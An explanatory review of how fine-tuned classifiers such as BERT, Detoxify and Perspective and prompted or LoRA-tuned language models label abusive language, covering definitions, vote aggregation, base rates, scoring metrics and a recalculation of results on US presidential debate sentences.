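# Large language models and fine-tuned classifiers as annotators of abusive language

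## What counts as abusive language, and how is a label scored?

Abusive language covers text that insults, demeans, threatens or intimidates people. Online platforms look for it so they can remove comments, block the users who write them or decide what a moderator should read first. Researchers count it to learn how common it is and what provokes it. Both groups need labels, which are decisions about whether each comment is abusive, and they usually need more than people can produce. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, counted 63 million comments posted on English Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015 and had crowdworkers label fewer than 120,000 of them.

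Software labels the rest. For years that software was a classifier, a model that learns from comments people have already labeled. The best known is Perspective, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) report that Perspective will close at the end of 2026, and they expect large language models to replace it. These models can label comments from written instructions alone, or after further training on labeled examples.

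An annotator is any person or model that labels comments, and a rater is a human annotator. Researchers judge an annotator by comparing its labels with gold labels, which normally come from a vote among several raters. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which question the raters answered and how the researchers counted their votes.

### Four overlapping terms

A *personal attack* is a remark that insults, belittles or threatens a person rather than criticising their argument. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, points out that a personal attack singles out an individual but need not be motivated by that person's identity. *Hate speech* attacks people because of their race, religion, gender or other group identity, and it need not address anyone in particular.

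Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably make someone leave the discussion. The API gives separate scores for attributes including insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks.

*Offensive language* depends partly on vocabulary. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019) defines it for OLID, a widely used collection of tweets. A tweet is offensive if it contains a veiled or direct insult or threat, or if it contains a swear word, even one with no target. Further labels record whether the offense has a target and whether that target is an individual or a group, so a researcher could approximate a set of personal attacks by keeping only the insults to individuals.

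Some invented sentences show where the terms part ways.

| Sentence | Personal attack | Toxic (Perspective) | Offensive (OLID) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're too stupid to edit this page." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Women are too stupid to vote." | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "I missed the damn bus again." | no | no | yes | no |
| "What a pointless thread. Don't bother posting here." | no | probably | doubtful | no |

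The first sentence is the clearest case. It is not hate speech because it is a personal attack and nothing in it concerns a group. The last sentence is a judgment call, and raters would probably disagree about it.

*Understanding Abuse* (2017) proposes a typology with two dimensions. Abuse may target a specific individual or a generalized group, which is roughly how the first two sentences differ. It may also be explicit or implicit, a distinction that applies to all four terms. Implicit abuse contains no slur or swear word, and a reader may need the surrounding conversation to recognize it. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, give an example from Twitter. The writer of one tweet claimed that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States. Their classifier labeled the tweet neither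 hateful nor offensive, apparently because it lacked the usual abusive words.

Researchers do not use the terms consistently. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compares the labeling schemes of 18 datasets. In one, "hate speech" covers only threats and incitement to violence, while insults, humiliation and discrimination count as "offensive language". Other datasets call all of these hate speech. The meaning of "toxic" also varies. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, use it for vulgar or profane text, so the missed bus example would be toxic by their definition but not by Perspective's. They report that very few computer science papers on the subject state a definition.

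Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, sort six definitions by scope. The narrow ones require an attack on an identity group. The medium ones, including OLID's, also count insults, threats and profanity unrelated to identity. The broad ones, including Perspective's, count anything rude, disrespectful or discouraging. The ordering is useful, but a broader definition does not always cover everything a narrower one does. One broad definition, written for chat in online games, explicitly exempts a "damn!" that isn't aimed at any player, while OLID's medium definition counts any swear word.

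The boundary between hate speech and offensive language matters most in practice because the same words appear in both. Davidson and colleagues mention people who quote rap lyrics and teenagers who use homophobic slurs while playing video games. They gave their raters a definition of hate speech and told them that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a tweet hateful. The raters still tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hate and sexist terms as merely offensive. The definition covers any targeted group and doesn't call for that difference, so the gold labels partly reflect the raters' own view of what hate is.

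### How votes become gold labels

The Wikipedia corpus of Wulczyn and colleagues shows the process in detail. It has also been influential, since Perspective's toxicity classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments labeled by crowdworkers.

The researchers asked raters, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Raters could answer that the comment attacked its recipient ("you suck"), attacked a third party ("Bob sucks"), reported or quoted an attack ("Bob said Henri sucks"), contained another kind of attack, or contained none. The researchers tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. They ignored the distinctions among kinds of attack in their analysis, so a comment complaining about someone else's insult could apparently count the same as the insult.

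Each rater first had to pass a test of ten questions with known answers, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% lost access to the task. This removed roughly the worst 2% of raters. During the work, one in every ten questions was also a test question. At least ten raters labeled each comment.

The researchers began with a random sample of 37,611 comments, and raters called only 0.9% of them attacks, or about 340. That rate is a fair estimate of how common attacks are on Wikipedia, but 340 examples are too few to train a classifier well. So the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The merged corpus has a base rate (the share of comments whose gold label is abusive) of 11.7%, which reflects the mix of the two samples, not the rate of attacks in any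 part of Wikipedia.

Researchers usually combine the ten votes into one label by majority, so a comment that seven of ten raters call an attack gets the label "attack". The alternative is to keep the vote share, which here is 0.7. A comment that all ten raters call an attack gets the same majority label as one that six do, and only the vote share preserves the difference. The score from a classifier trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while the score from one trained on vote shares estimates the fraction of raters who would.

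Wulczyn and colleagues trained four pairs of models, one in each pair on vote shares and the other on the majority's verdict. They measured each model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect ranking). The model trained on vote shares did better in every pair, raising the AUC from 95.9% to 96.6% in the best pair. This small gain is slightly surprising because the test was to predict the majority's verdict, which the other models had trained on.

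Other corpora count votes differently. In Civil Comments, a large archive of comments on news sites, Yue and Vance call a comment toxic when at least half of its raters do. Two-thirds of the comments they use have only four raters, so two votes can be enough. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed each Wikipedia conversation to three raters and counted a personal attack only if all three saw one. The choice of rule can change the base rate severalfold. In the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, 5% were hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3% by unanimous vote.

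Raters also see different amounts of context. Those for Civil Comments and for the corpus of Wulczyn and colleagues judged each comment alone. Zhang and colleagues had raters read the whole conversation and name the target, reasoning that whether a remark is hostile can depend on what came before it. They described a personal attack as a "rude, insulting, or disrespectful" comment toward another user, which is nearly Perspective's wording for toxicity with a target added. They had also used Perspective to choose which conversations raters would read, so their corpus probably has too few of the attacks that Perspective tends to miss.

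Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset builders should decide in advance what the labels are for. In descriptive labeling, raters give their own views, as in an opinion survey, and disagreement is information. In prescriptive labeling, raters all apply one rule so that a model can learn to apply it consistently, and disagreement points to a mistake or an unclear rule. Röttger and colleagues say most datasets were built without deliberately choosing either approach. The Wikipedia corpus seems to be one of these. Its raters interpreted "personal attack" for themselves, as in descriptive labeling, but took an entry test with set correct answers. Their agreement was moderate at best, and the corpus's creators noted that the 4,053 crowdworkers, about whom they knew little, might not see attacks where Wikipedia's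 editors do.

The table below gives base rates for several corpora, as Wulczyn and colleagues, Yue and Vance, and Casanova and colleagues report them.

| Corpus | Text | Gold label marks | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random sample | discussion pages | personal attack | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia, around blocks | discussion pages | personal attack | 16.9% |
| Conversations Gone Awry | Wikipedia discussion pages | personal attack | 10.9% |
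| Civil Comments, reply threads | news comments | toxicity | 7.6% |
| Davidson and colleagues | tweets | hate speech | 5.8% |
| OLID | tweets | offensive language | 33.2% |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | Reddit threads | abuse | 16.2% |
| Gab conversations | posts on Gab, a social network | hate speech | 43.3% |

Much of this spread comes from how researchers collected the text. The Gab conversations came from a search for hateful keywords, and half of the conversations in Conversations Gone Awry were chosen because they end in an attack. Only the first row is close to what a moderator would see in an ordinary day's comments.

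### Scoring an annotator

Most scores depend on base rates. In an invented sample of 1,000 comments, 80 are labeled abusive in the gold data and 920 harmless. An annotator flags 60 of the abusive comments and misses 20. It also flags 90 of the harmless comments and correctly leaves the other 830 unflagged.

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold labels, which here is (60 + 830) / 1,000, or 89%. An annotator that flagged nothing would match on 920 comments and reach 92%.

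Precision and recall look at the abusive class alone. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are abusive by the gold labels, here 60 / 150 = 0.40. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the annotator finds, 60 / 80 = 0.75. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.75 / (0.40 + 0.75) = 0.52

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An annotator that flagged every comment would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.08. Its F1 would be 0.15, while an ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.54.

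The 0.52 is the F1 for the abusive class, called attack-class F1 when the label is a personal attack. The harmless class has its own F1, calculated the same way. The annotator leaves 850 comments unflagged, and 830 of them are harmless, out of 920 harmless comments, which gives an F1 of 0.938. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the two F1 scores, 0.73. Weighted F1 weights each score by its class's share of the comments, here 8% and 92%, and comes to 0.90.

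Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. With A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the accuracy, 0.89. To calculate E, suppose the annotator flagged 15% of comments at random. Since 8% of comments have the gold label "abusive", its labels would match the gold labels on "abusive" with probability 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012 and on "harmless" with probability 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.782. E is therefore 0.794, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.794) / (1 − 0.794) = 0.47. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

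| Score | This annotator | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| F1, abusive class | 0.52 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |

The figures in the middle column all describe the same 1,000 labels, so a paper could correctly report either 0.90 or 0.52 for this annotator. Weighted F1 is probably the least informative of the five measures when abuse is rare, since an annotator that labels nothing as abusive still scores 0.88.

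Kappa requires two annotators who have labeled the same comments. Crowdworkers each label a different batch, with some overlap, so Wulczyn and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. Observed disagreement is how often two ratings of the same comment differ, and chance disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from all comments would differ. Their corpus had an alpha of 0.45, which means that raters disagreed a little over half as often as ratings drawn at random would.

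Many classifiers give each comment a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which comments are flagged. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Wulczyn and colleagues set theirs at 0.425, where false alarms and misses were equal in number, so that the classifier's flag rate (the share of comments it flags) matched the share that raters called attacks. Precision and recall were then both 0.63. More than a third of the classifier's flags were wrong even though it flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, because harmless comments on Wikipedia outnumber attacks by about a hundred to one.

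The invented annotator's scores would also change with the base rate. Suppose it still finds 75% of abusive comments and flags about 10% of harmless ones, but moves to a corpus with the 0.9% base rate of the random Wikipedia sample. Its F1 on the abusive class falls from 0.52 to 0.12 and its kappa from 0.47 to 0.10. At the 16.9% base rate of the comments around blocks, F1 would be 0.67 and kappa 0.60. Accuracy would be slightly higher in the random sample (90%) than around blocks (88%), even though F1 and kappa are much lower there. A real annotator's rates would change between the two samples, since the harmless comments of a user about to be blocked are presumably harder to judge than most. Still, two F1 scores from corpora with different base rates are not comparable, even when both concern personal attacks on the same website.

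Published results contain gaps as wide as the one in the invented example. Davidson and colleagues' best classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90. For hate speech, the class they cared about, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which works out to an F1 of 0.51. They reported both the overall and hate speech figures and pointed out the difference.

Accuracy also needs careful interpretation. In one experiment, Casanova and colleagues had language models label those tweets for hate speech using definitions from other datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 89%, depending on the definition. Since 5.8% of the tweets were hate speech, an annotator that flagged nothing would have scored about 94%. The models may well have found much of the hate speech, but accuracy can't show whether they did. Edman and colleagues mostly report macro-F1, and Yue and Vance rely on kappa and false-positive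 rates, so nobody can rank the models in these three papers by their headline numbers. A fair comparison would need counts of hits, misses and false alarms on the same comments.

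## How does each kind of model turn a comment into a label?

Suppose a researcher has a million comments to check for personal attacks, including "You're too stupid to edit this page." An encoder fine-tuned on human labels would return a probability that the comment is an attack. A chat model would follow written instructions and answer in text. The researcher could also take an open language model, one whose weights anyone can download, and tune it on labeled examples. All three would probably label this comment an attack, but they differ in where their standard for an attack comes from and in how easily the researcher can change how many comments they flag.

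### A fine-tuned encoder

Most encoders in this field descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT's software puts the comment in lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example has ten: "you", an apostrophe, "re", "too", "stupid", "to", "edit", "this", "page" and the full stop. The software also adds a marker token at each end. It cuts off long comments, so an insult at the end of one may never reach the model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) kept 128 tokens of each TikTok comment, while Yue and Vance gave their classifiers up to 256.

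Each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard-sized BERT. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, and in each one a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before and after it. By the last layer, the vector for "stupid" reflects the "you're" that precedes it, so it differs from the vector for the same word in "my stupid printer". BERT gained this ability in pre-training, when it learned, without human labels, to predict words hidden at random in books and Wikipedia articles.

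A classification head turns the result into a label. It usually takes the vector of the front marker, which by now carries information from the whole comment, and computes one score per class. For two classes the head has only 1,538 weights, and they start at random values. Suppose that after training it gives the example a score of 1.4 for "attack" and −0.6 for "harmless". The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

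p(attack) = e^1.4 / (e^1.4 + e^−0.6) = 0.88

The training loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the model assigns to the gold label. If the gold label is "attack", the loss here is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If it is "harmless", the loss is −ln 0.12, or 2.1. After each small batch of comments, the training software adjusts the head's weights and BERT's 110 million weights to reduce the loss.

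When abuse is rare, a model can be accurate overall while missing all of it. In *Analysing Personal Attacks in U.S. Presidential Debates*, Goyal, Chandra and Singh (2025) labeled 2,239 sentences and found 350 attacks, so a model that called every sentence harmless would be right 84% of the time. When training their model, they weighted the loss by the inverse of each class's frequency, which made an error on an attack count 5.4 times as much as an error on a harmless sentence.

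The weights make the model behave as if half of its training sentences had been attacks. A sentence with a true 20% chance of being an attack should get a score of about 0.57, and the usual threshold of 0.5 flags any sentence with a chance above 16%, the base rate of attacks in the debates. The weighting helps to find attacks, but the scores can't be read as probabilities.

Hakimi and colleagues combined class weights with focal loss, which multiplies each comment's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the gold label. A comment with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. Training therefore concentrates on difficult comments. In abuse data, the raters presumably mislabeled some of these.

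HateBERT and Detoxify are two well-known products of this approach, but only Detoxify is ready to use. Edman and colleagues describe HateBERT as BERT with further pre-training on a million posts from banned Reddit communities. It was trained to predict hidden words in abusive text, but it still needs a classification head and labeled examples before it can classify anything. Goyal and colleagues tried it on the debates before training it on their own labels. It flagged about 93% of sentences, and 15.9% of its flags were correct, barely above the 15.6% base rate. They attribute this result to the difference between Reddit posts and formal speech. They may be right, but a classification head with random weights could produce similar figures.

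Detoxify, which Unitary released in 2020, comes with a trained head. Its original version is a BERT model tuned on Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, published for a competition. A later version uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, tuned on labels from Civil Comments. Detoxify computes a separate probability for each attribute, such as toxicity, insult or threat, so one comment can score high on several.

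The remaining step is to choose a threshold, which can greatly affect the labels even when the model stays the same. Yue and Vance ran the original Detoxify on 1.25 million news comments, of which raters had called 7.6% toxic. At a threshold of 0.6, it flagged 3.8% of the comments. When they lowered the threshold until Detoxify flagged as many comments as the raters had, the share of toxic comments it found rose from 35% to 54%, and the share of harmless comments it flagged rose from 1.2% to 3.8%.

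### Perspective and its closure

Perspective was also trained on rater labels, but it runs on Google's servers and users never get a copy. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

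The closure affects a lot of research. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter their training text. The service covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

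Hartmann and colleagues' most serious complaint is that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog. A researcher could submit the same comment twice, months apart, and get different scores with no explanation. They cite a test on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models will continue them in a toxic way. Rescoring it with a later version of Perspective moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in a widely used toxicity benchmark. Retraining was useful because slurs and coded language change, but without fixed versions nobody could tell whether scores had changed because of online speech or because of the model. Nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after the shutdown.

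The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalized them against a set of comments in which half were toxic, which has the same effect as the class weights above. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that balanced set, it would mean about a 16% chance in news comments with a base rate of 7.6%. Researchers turned scores into labels with thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting which one they used. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation.

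Some of this criticism was possible because Jigsaw disclosed so much. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that it published model descriptions, training data and evaluations of its models' biases, and that closed competitors offer no comparable evidence. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores as a fixed point of comparison, but not to score new comments.

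Researchers can keep the exact Detoxify file, so the version they use doesn't change. The model still reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, because it was trained on labels from Jigsaw's competitions. With a commercial chat model, researchers can write any definition, but the provider may change or withdraw the model, much as Jigsaw did. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions for new projects, and they ask anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity to publish its settings and prompts.

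### A prompted chat model

To label a comment with a chat model, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the comment, a question and usually a definition. Yue and Vance gave their models the question that the Civil Comments raters had answered. They included definitions of "very toxic" and "toxic", listed "hard to say" and "not toxic" as further options, and asked for a single letter. Goyal and colleagues defined a personal attack as a remark about someone's character, intelligence, appearance or other traits unrelated to the debate, and asked for a 1 or a 0.

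A large language model processes the prompt as tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This doesn't change the model's weights, even with a few-shot prompt, which places some comments and their correct answers before the new comment. Those examples affect only that one reply.

The order of the label and the justification matters because the model writes from left to right. Goyal and colleagues asked for the label first and a justification second, so the justification could not have influenced the label unless the model had also reasoned before it replied. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) asked for a short justification first and then a yes or no.

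The simplest way to read a language model's answer is to take the word or letter it writes. Yue and Vance's program searched each reply for an option letter and counted A and B as toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an unusable reply to about one comment in 8,000. But the same prompt doesn't always produce the same letter. When Yue and Vance labeled a sample again in a later batch, 2.4% of Haiku's flags changed.

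When a model answers with a letter, the researcher has little control over the flag rate. With four options, the researcher can count only "very toxic" as a flag or extend the flags to "hard to say", but can't set a cutoff between two options. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow even that choice. Rewording the question can change the rate, but no one can set the size of the change in advance. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of Hakimi and colleagues' comments as anti-immigrant when they asked one overall question, and 21.8% when they split it in two.

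Researchers get finer control by using the probability the model gives each letter. Suppose that, after the prompt, a model gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.45, C 0.15 and D 0.20, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The four letters sum to 0.90, so the toxicity score, which is the share on A and B, is (0.10 + 0.45) / 0.90 = 0.61. With a score for every comment, the researcher can put the threshold anywhere. Yue and Vance did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which an open model always provides and a commercial service may not.

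A third option is to ask for a rating from 0 to 100. This works with any chat model because the rating is ordinary text. Yue and Vance had Haiku rate comments under Perspective's definition of toxicity, then flagged the highest-rated ones. Many comments can share a rating, so the researcher also needs a rule for ties, which Yue and Vance broke at random.

The flag rates below are from Yue and Vance's news comments. Raters judged a 5% sample of the comments and called about 7.6% of that sample toxic.

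| What the researcher reads | Model | Which comments count as toxic | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Claude Haiku 5.5 | "toxic" or "very toxic" | 22.3% |
| Token probability | Qwen2.5-7B | probability above 0.5 | 57.0% |
| Token probability | Qwen2.5-7B | the highest, to match the raters' rate | 7.5% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | the highest, to match the raters' rate | 7.5% |

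Qwen's two rows come from the same probabilities. A value above 0.5 meant that the model favored the toxic letters, which it did for more than half of all comments, not that most raters would call the comment toxic. The higher threshold corrected the number of flags but could not change Qwen's ranking of the comments. Qwen found 92% of the toxic comments at the lower threshold and 28% at the higher one. Choosing a threshold that matches the raters' rate requires knowing that rate, so the researcher needs human labels for at least a sample.

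Token probabilities can also provide a label when a model's reply doesn't. Some models refuse to discuss hateful text, or give an explanation but no answer. In these cases, Girón and colleagues added the opening of the required answer format to the end of the model's reply and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. This always yields a label, but it is less clear whether a label obtained after a refusal is as trustworthy as an ordinary one.

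### An open model tuned with LoRA

Fine-tuning a large language model in full means adjusting billions of weights, and the training software must also store gradients and other working values for each of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher chooses a small rank r, and α scales the correction. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, full tuning would train 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 3,072 numbers each, or 98,304 together, about 1% as many.

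The saving comes with a restriction, because the correction can depend on only 16 combinations of the input. A compresses the 3,072 numbers that enter the matrix into 16, and B expands those 16 back to 3,072. This restriction seems reasonable for a task such as labeling attacks, since the model can already process English and needs to learn only which comments the raters considered attacks. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, the researcher can add the correction to W and run the model at its original speed.

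Published values of rank and α vary. In *Fine-Tuning Llama 2 Large Language Models for Detecting Online Sexual Predatory Chats*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2024) used rank 8 and an α of 16 for several tasks, including detecting abusive comments in Urdu, so α/r was 2. Girón and colleagues used rank 8 and an α of 32, for a factor of 4. Edman and colleagues set both to 32, for a factor of 1. These factors aren't directly comparable, because the learning rate also affects how far the correction moves.

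QLoRA reduces the memory further by storing each fixed weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one and stores a scale for each block of weights. A and B keep their higher precision. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the largest that Girón and colleagues tuned, this shrinks the weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 14, before some overhead. Edman and colleagues used QLoRA to tune Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. Training took about a day on one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, and a 32-billion-parameter version took about four days.

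The tuned model can produce its label through a classification head or as text. Girón and colleagues attached a head to the last token's vector. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can include information from the entire comment, whereas BERT's front marker can include information from the text after it. A head always returns a probability for each class, and the researcher sets a threshold, as with an encoder.

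Edman and colleagues trained their models to answer in text. Each training example was formatted as a short conversation in which the user gave a comment and a question, and the correct reply was "yes", "no" or an option letter. Letters worked much better than the full names of the categories. A model that answers in text can handle many labeling schemes because the question can name a different category each time, whereas a classification head has a fixed set of classes. However, the model, especially a small one, may write something that isn't a label. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers would prevent this and also give the researcher a score to threshold.

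When a model writes its label as text, training also depends on which tokens count toward the loss. Edman and colleagues counted only those in the reply. Goyal and colleagues, who tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on their debate sentences, report a final training loss of 2.23. A model that gave two one-token answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so their loss probably covered much more than the label. It may have included the debate text itself, in which case most of the training went into predicting that text.

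### What human labels contribute

A fine-tuned encoder and a LoRA-tuned model both learn what the raters did, which may differ from what the raters' instructions said. A model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets will probably treat sexist slurs more leniently than racist ones, as their raters did. They also learn roughly how often to flag comments. Three of the classifiers that Yue and Vance ran were trained at least partly on Civil Comments labels, and at their usual thresholds they flagged between 5.2% and 8.3% of the news comments, close to the raters' 7.6%. The match is less impressive because some of those comments were in the classifiers' training data. Four classifiers trained on other data flagged between 3.8% and 37.3%.

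The base rate a classifier learns in training is useful only for data with a similar rate. A classifier trained on the merged Wikipedia corpus, in which 11.7% of comments are attacks, will probably score a random day's comments too high, since only 0.9% of them are attacks. Class weights also distort the learned rate, so a researcher who uses them should choose the threshold on labeled comments with a realistic share of attacks.

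Pooling datasets mixes the habits of different groups of raters. In their standard question, Edman and colleagues asked whether a text belonged to a category such as "hateful", without giving the source dataset's definition, because many definitions weren't available. Where two groups of raters applied a category differently, the model could use only the text's style to tell which group to follow.

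A chat model with a zero-shot prompt learns none of this from the raters. It gets a written definition, and its sense of what counts as "rude" or "disrespectful" comes from pre-training and its developer's later training. Raters apply Perspective's definition of toxicity to 7.6% of news comments, but nothing in the definition implies that rate rather than 22%. Few-shot examples give the model some human judgments, but they can suggest the wrong base rate. One of Yue and Vance's prompts contained four toxic comments and four harmless ones, a far higher proportion of toxic comments than on the site.

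Girón and colleagues' main method combines prompting and training. Their chat model answers ten narrow questions about each comment, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur or merely quotes someone else, but doesn't decide whether the comment is hate speech. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, then learns from human labels which combinations of answers count as hate speech. The raters' habits can shape those rules but don't affect how the chat model answers the questions.

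## How well do the models label personal attacks?

In 2025, Goyal and colleagues had five chat models and a fine-tuned BERT label the same 224 sentences from US presidential debates. The best chat model, DeepSeek-V3, had an F1 of 0.80 on the attack class. BERT had 0.68, below four of the five chat models. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.89 for BERT, but that is a weighted F1 and isn't comparable with DeepSeek-V3's 0.80.

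That comparison included only 35 attacks. Chat models also did fairly well in much larger tests on Wikipedia and YouTube comments. However, attacks are far more common in all of these corpora than in ordinary discussion.

### The debate sentences

Goyal and colleagues divided transcripts of six debates, two each from the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections, into 2,239 short pieces of speech, which they call sentences. The median length is about 11 words. Of these sentences, 350 (15.6%) are attacks. The rate ranged from 12.6% in the September 2020 debate to 27.2% in the June 2024 debate. The researchers take the low figure as a sign of a more policy-focused debate, but that debate had more attacks than any other (108). It also had more than twice as many sentences as any other, perhaps because the speakers kept interrupting each other.

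The labels came from a codebook of ten questions, and a sentence counted as an attack if the answer to any of them was "yes". Some questions cover obvious attacks, such as name-calling or mocking an opponent's appearance. Others are much broader, such as whether the statement accuses someone of misconduct and whether it is "emotionally charged rather than fact-based".

The chat models' prompt did not include these questions. It limited attacks to remarks about personal traits and excluded criticism of policies, however strongly worded. For example, the invented sentence "This plan will wreck every family in America" could be an attack under the codebook, because it is more emotional than factual, but not under the prompt, because it is about a plan.

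This mismatch should have helped BERT, which learned from the labels themselves, but it may not have mattered much. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 each missed only three of the 35 attacks in the test, so at most a few of those attacks can have fallen outside the prompt's definition. Whoever labeled the sentences probably treated the ten questions as a guide rather than a strict checklist. Goyal and colleagues don't report how many raters they used or how often the raters agreed, so it is hard to know how well a careful person would score.

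### BERT against five chat models

The researchers trained BERT on 80% of the sentences, used 10% to decide when to stop training and tested it on the remaining 224. They report that it found 26 of the 35 attacks. Its accuracy was 88.84%, or 199 correct labels, so it must have labeled 173 of the 189 harmless sentences correctly and flagged the other 16 as attacks. These counts give a precision on attacks of 26/42 = 0.62, a recall of 26/35 = 0.74 and an F1 of 0.68.

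In the paper, BERT's recall is 88.84%, the same as its accuracy. Recall averaged over both classes in proportion to their size always equals accuracy, so this is a weighted recall, and the published F1 of 0.89 is weighted too. For the chat models, Goyal and colleagues published scores for the attack class alone.

The table below gives comparable figures for all six models. The chat models' attack-class F1 scores are as published. The counts, the other scores and BERT's attack-class F1 are recalculated from published figures.

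| Annotator | Attacks found (of 35) | False alarms (of 189) | Attack-class F1 | Weighted F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 11 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Grok 3 | 32 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 26 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 13 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
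| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |

BERT comes fifth on every overall score. It found as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised six more false alarms. Some of those may be due to its threshold, because the class weights used in training push BERT to flag more sentences, and Goyal and colleagues don't mention adjusting the threshold afterwards. BERT's AUC of 0.93 shows that it ranked the sentences well, so a stricter threshold, chosen on the validation sentences, might have narrowed the gap.

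BERT also had only about 280 attacks to train on. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs for Low-Resource Offensive Language* (2026) similarly found in a Danish test that untuned open models could beat fine-tuned BERT at detecting offensive language.

Random splitting put sentences from the same debate in both the training and test data, which could have made BERT's task too easy. The researchers therefore retrained it on the 2016 and 2020 debates and tested it on the September 2024 debate. It flagged 61 sentences, including 34 of the 38 attacks, for an attack-class F1 of 0.69. BERT thus did about as well on a debate it had never seen as it had with the random split. The paper reports a precision of 90.58% for this test and concludes that BERT rarely flagged neutral statements, but this is another weighted figure, and 27 of the 61 flagged sentences were not attacks.

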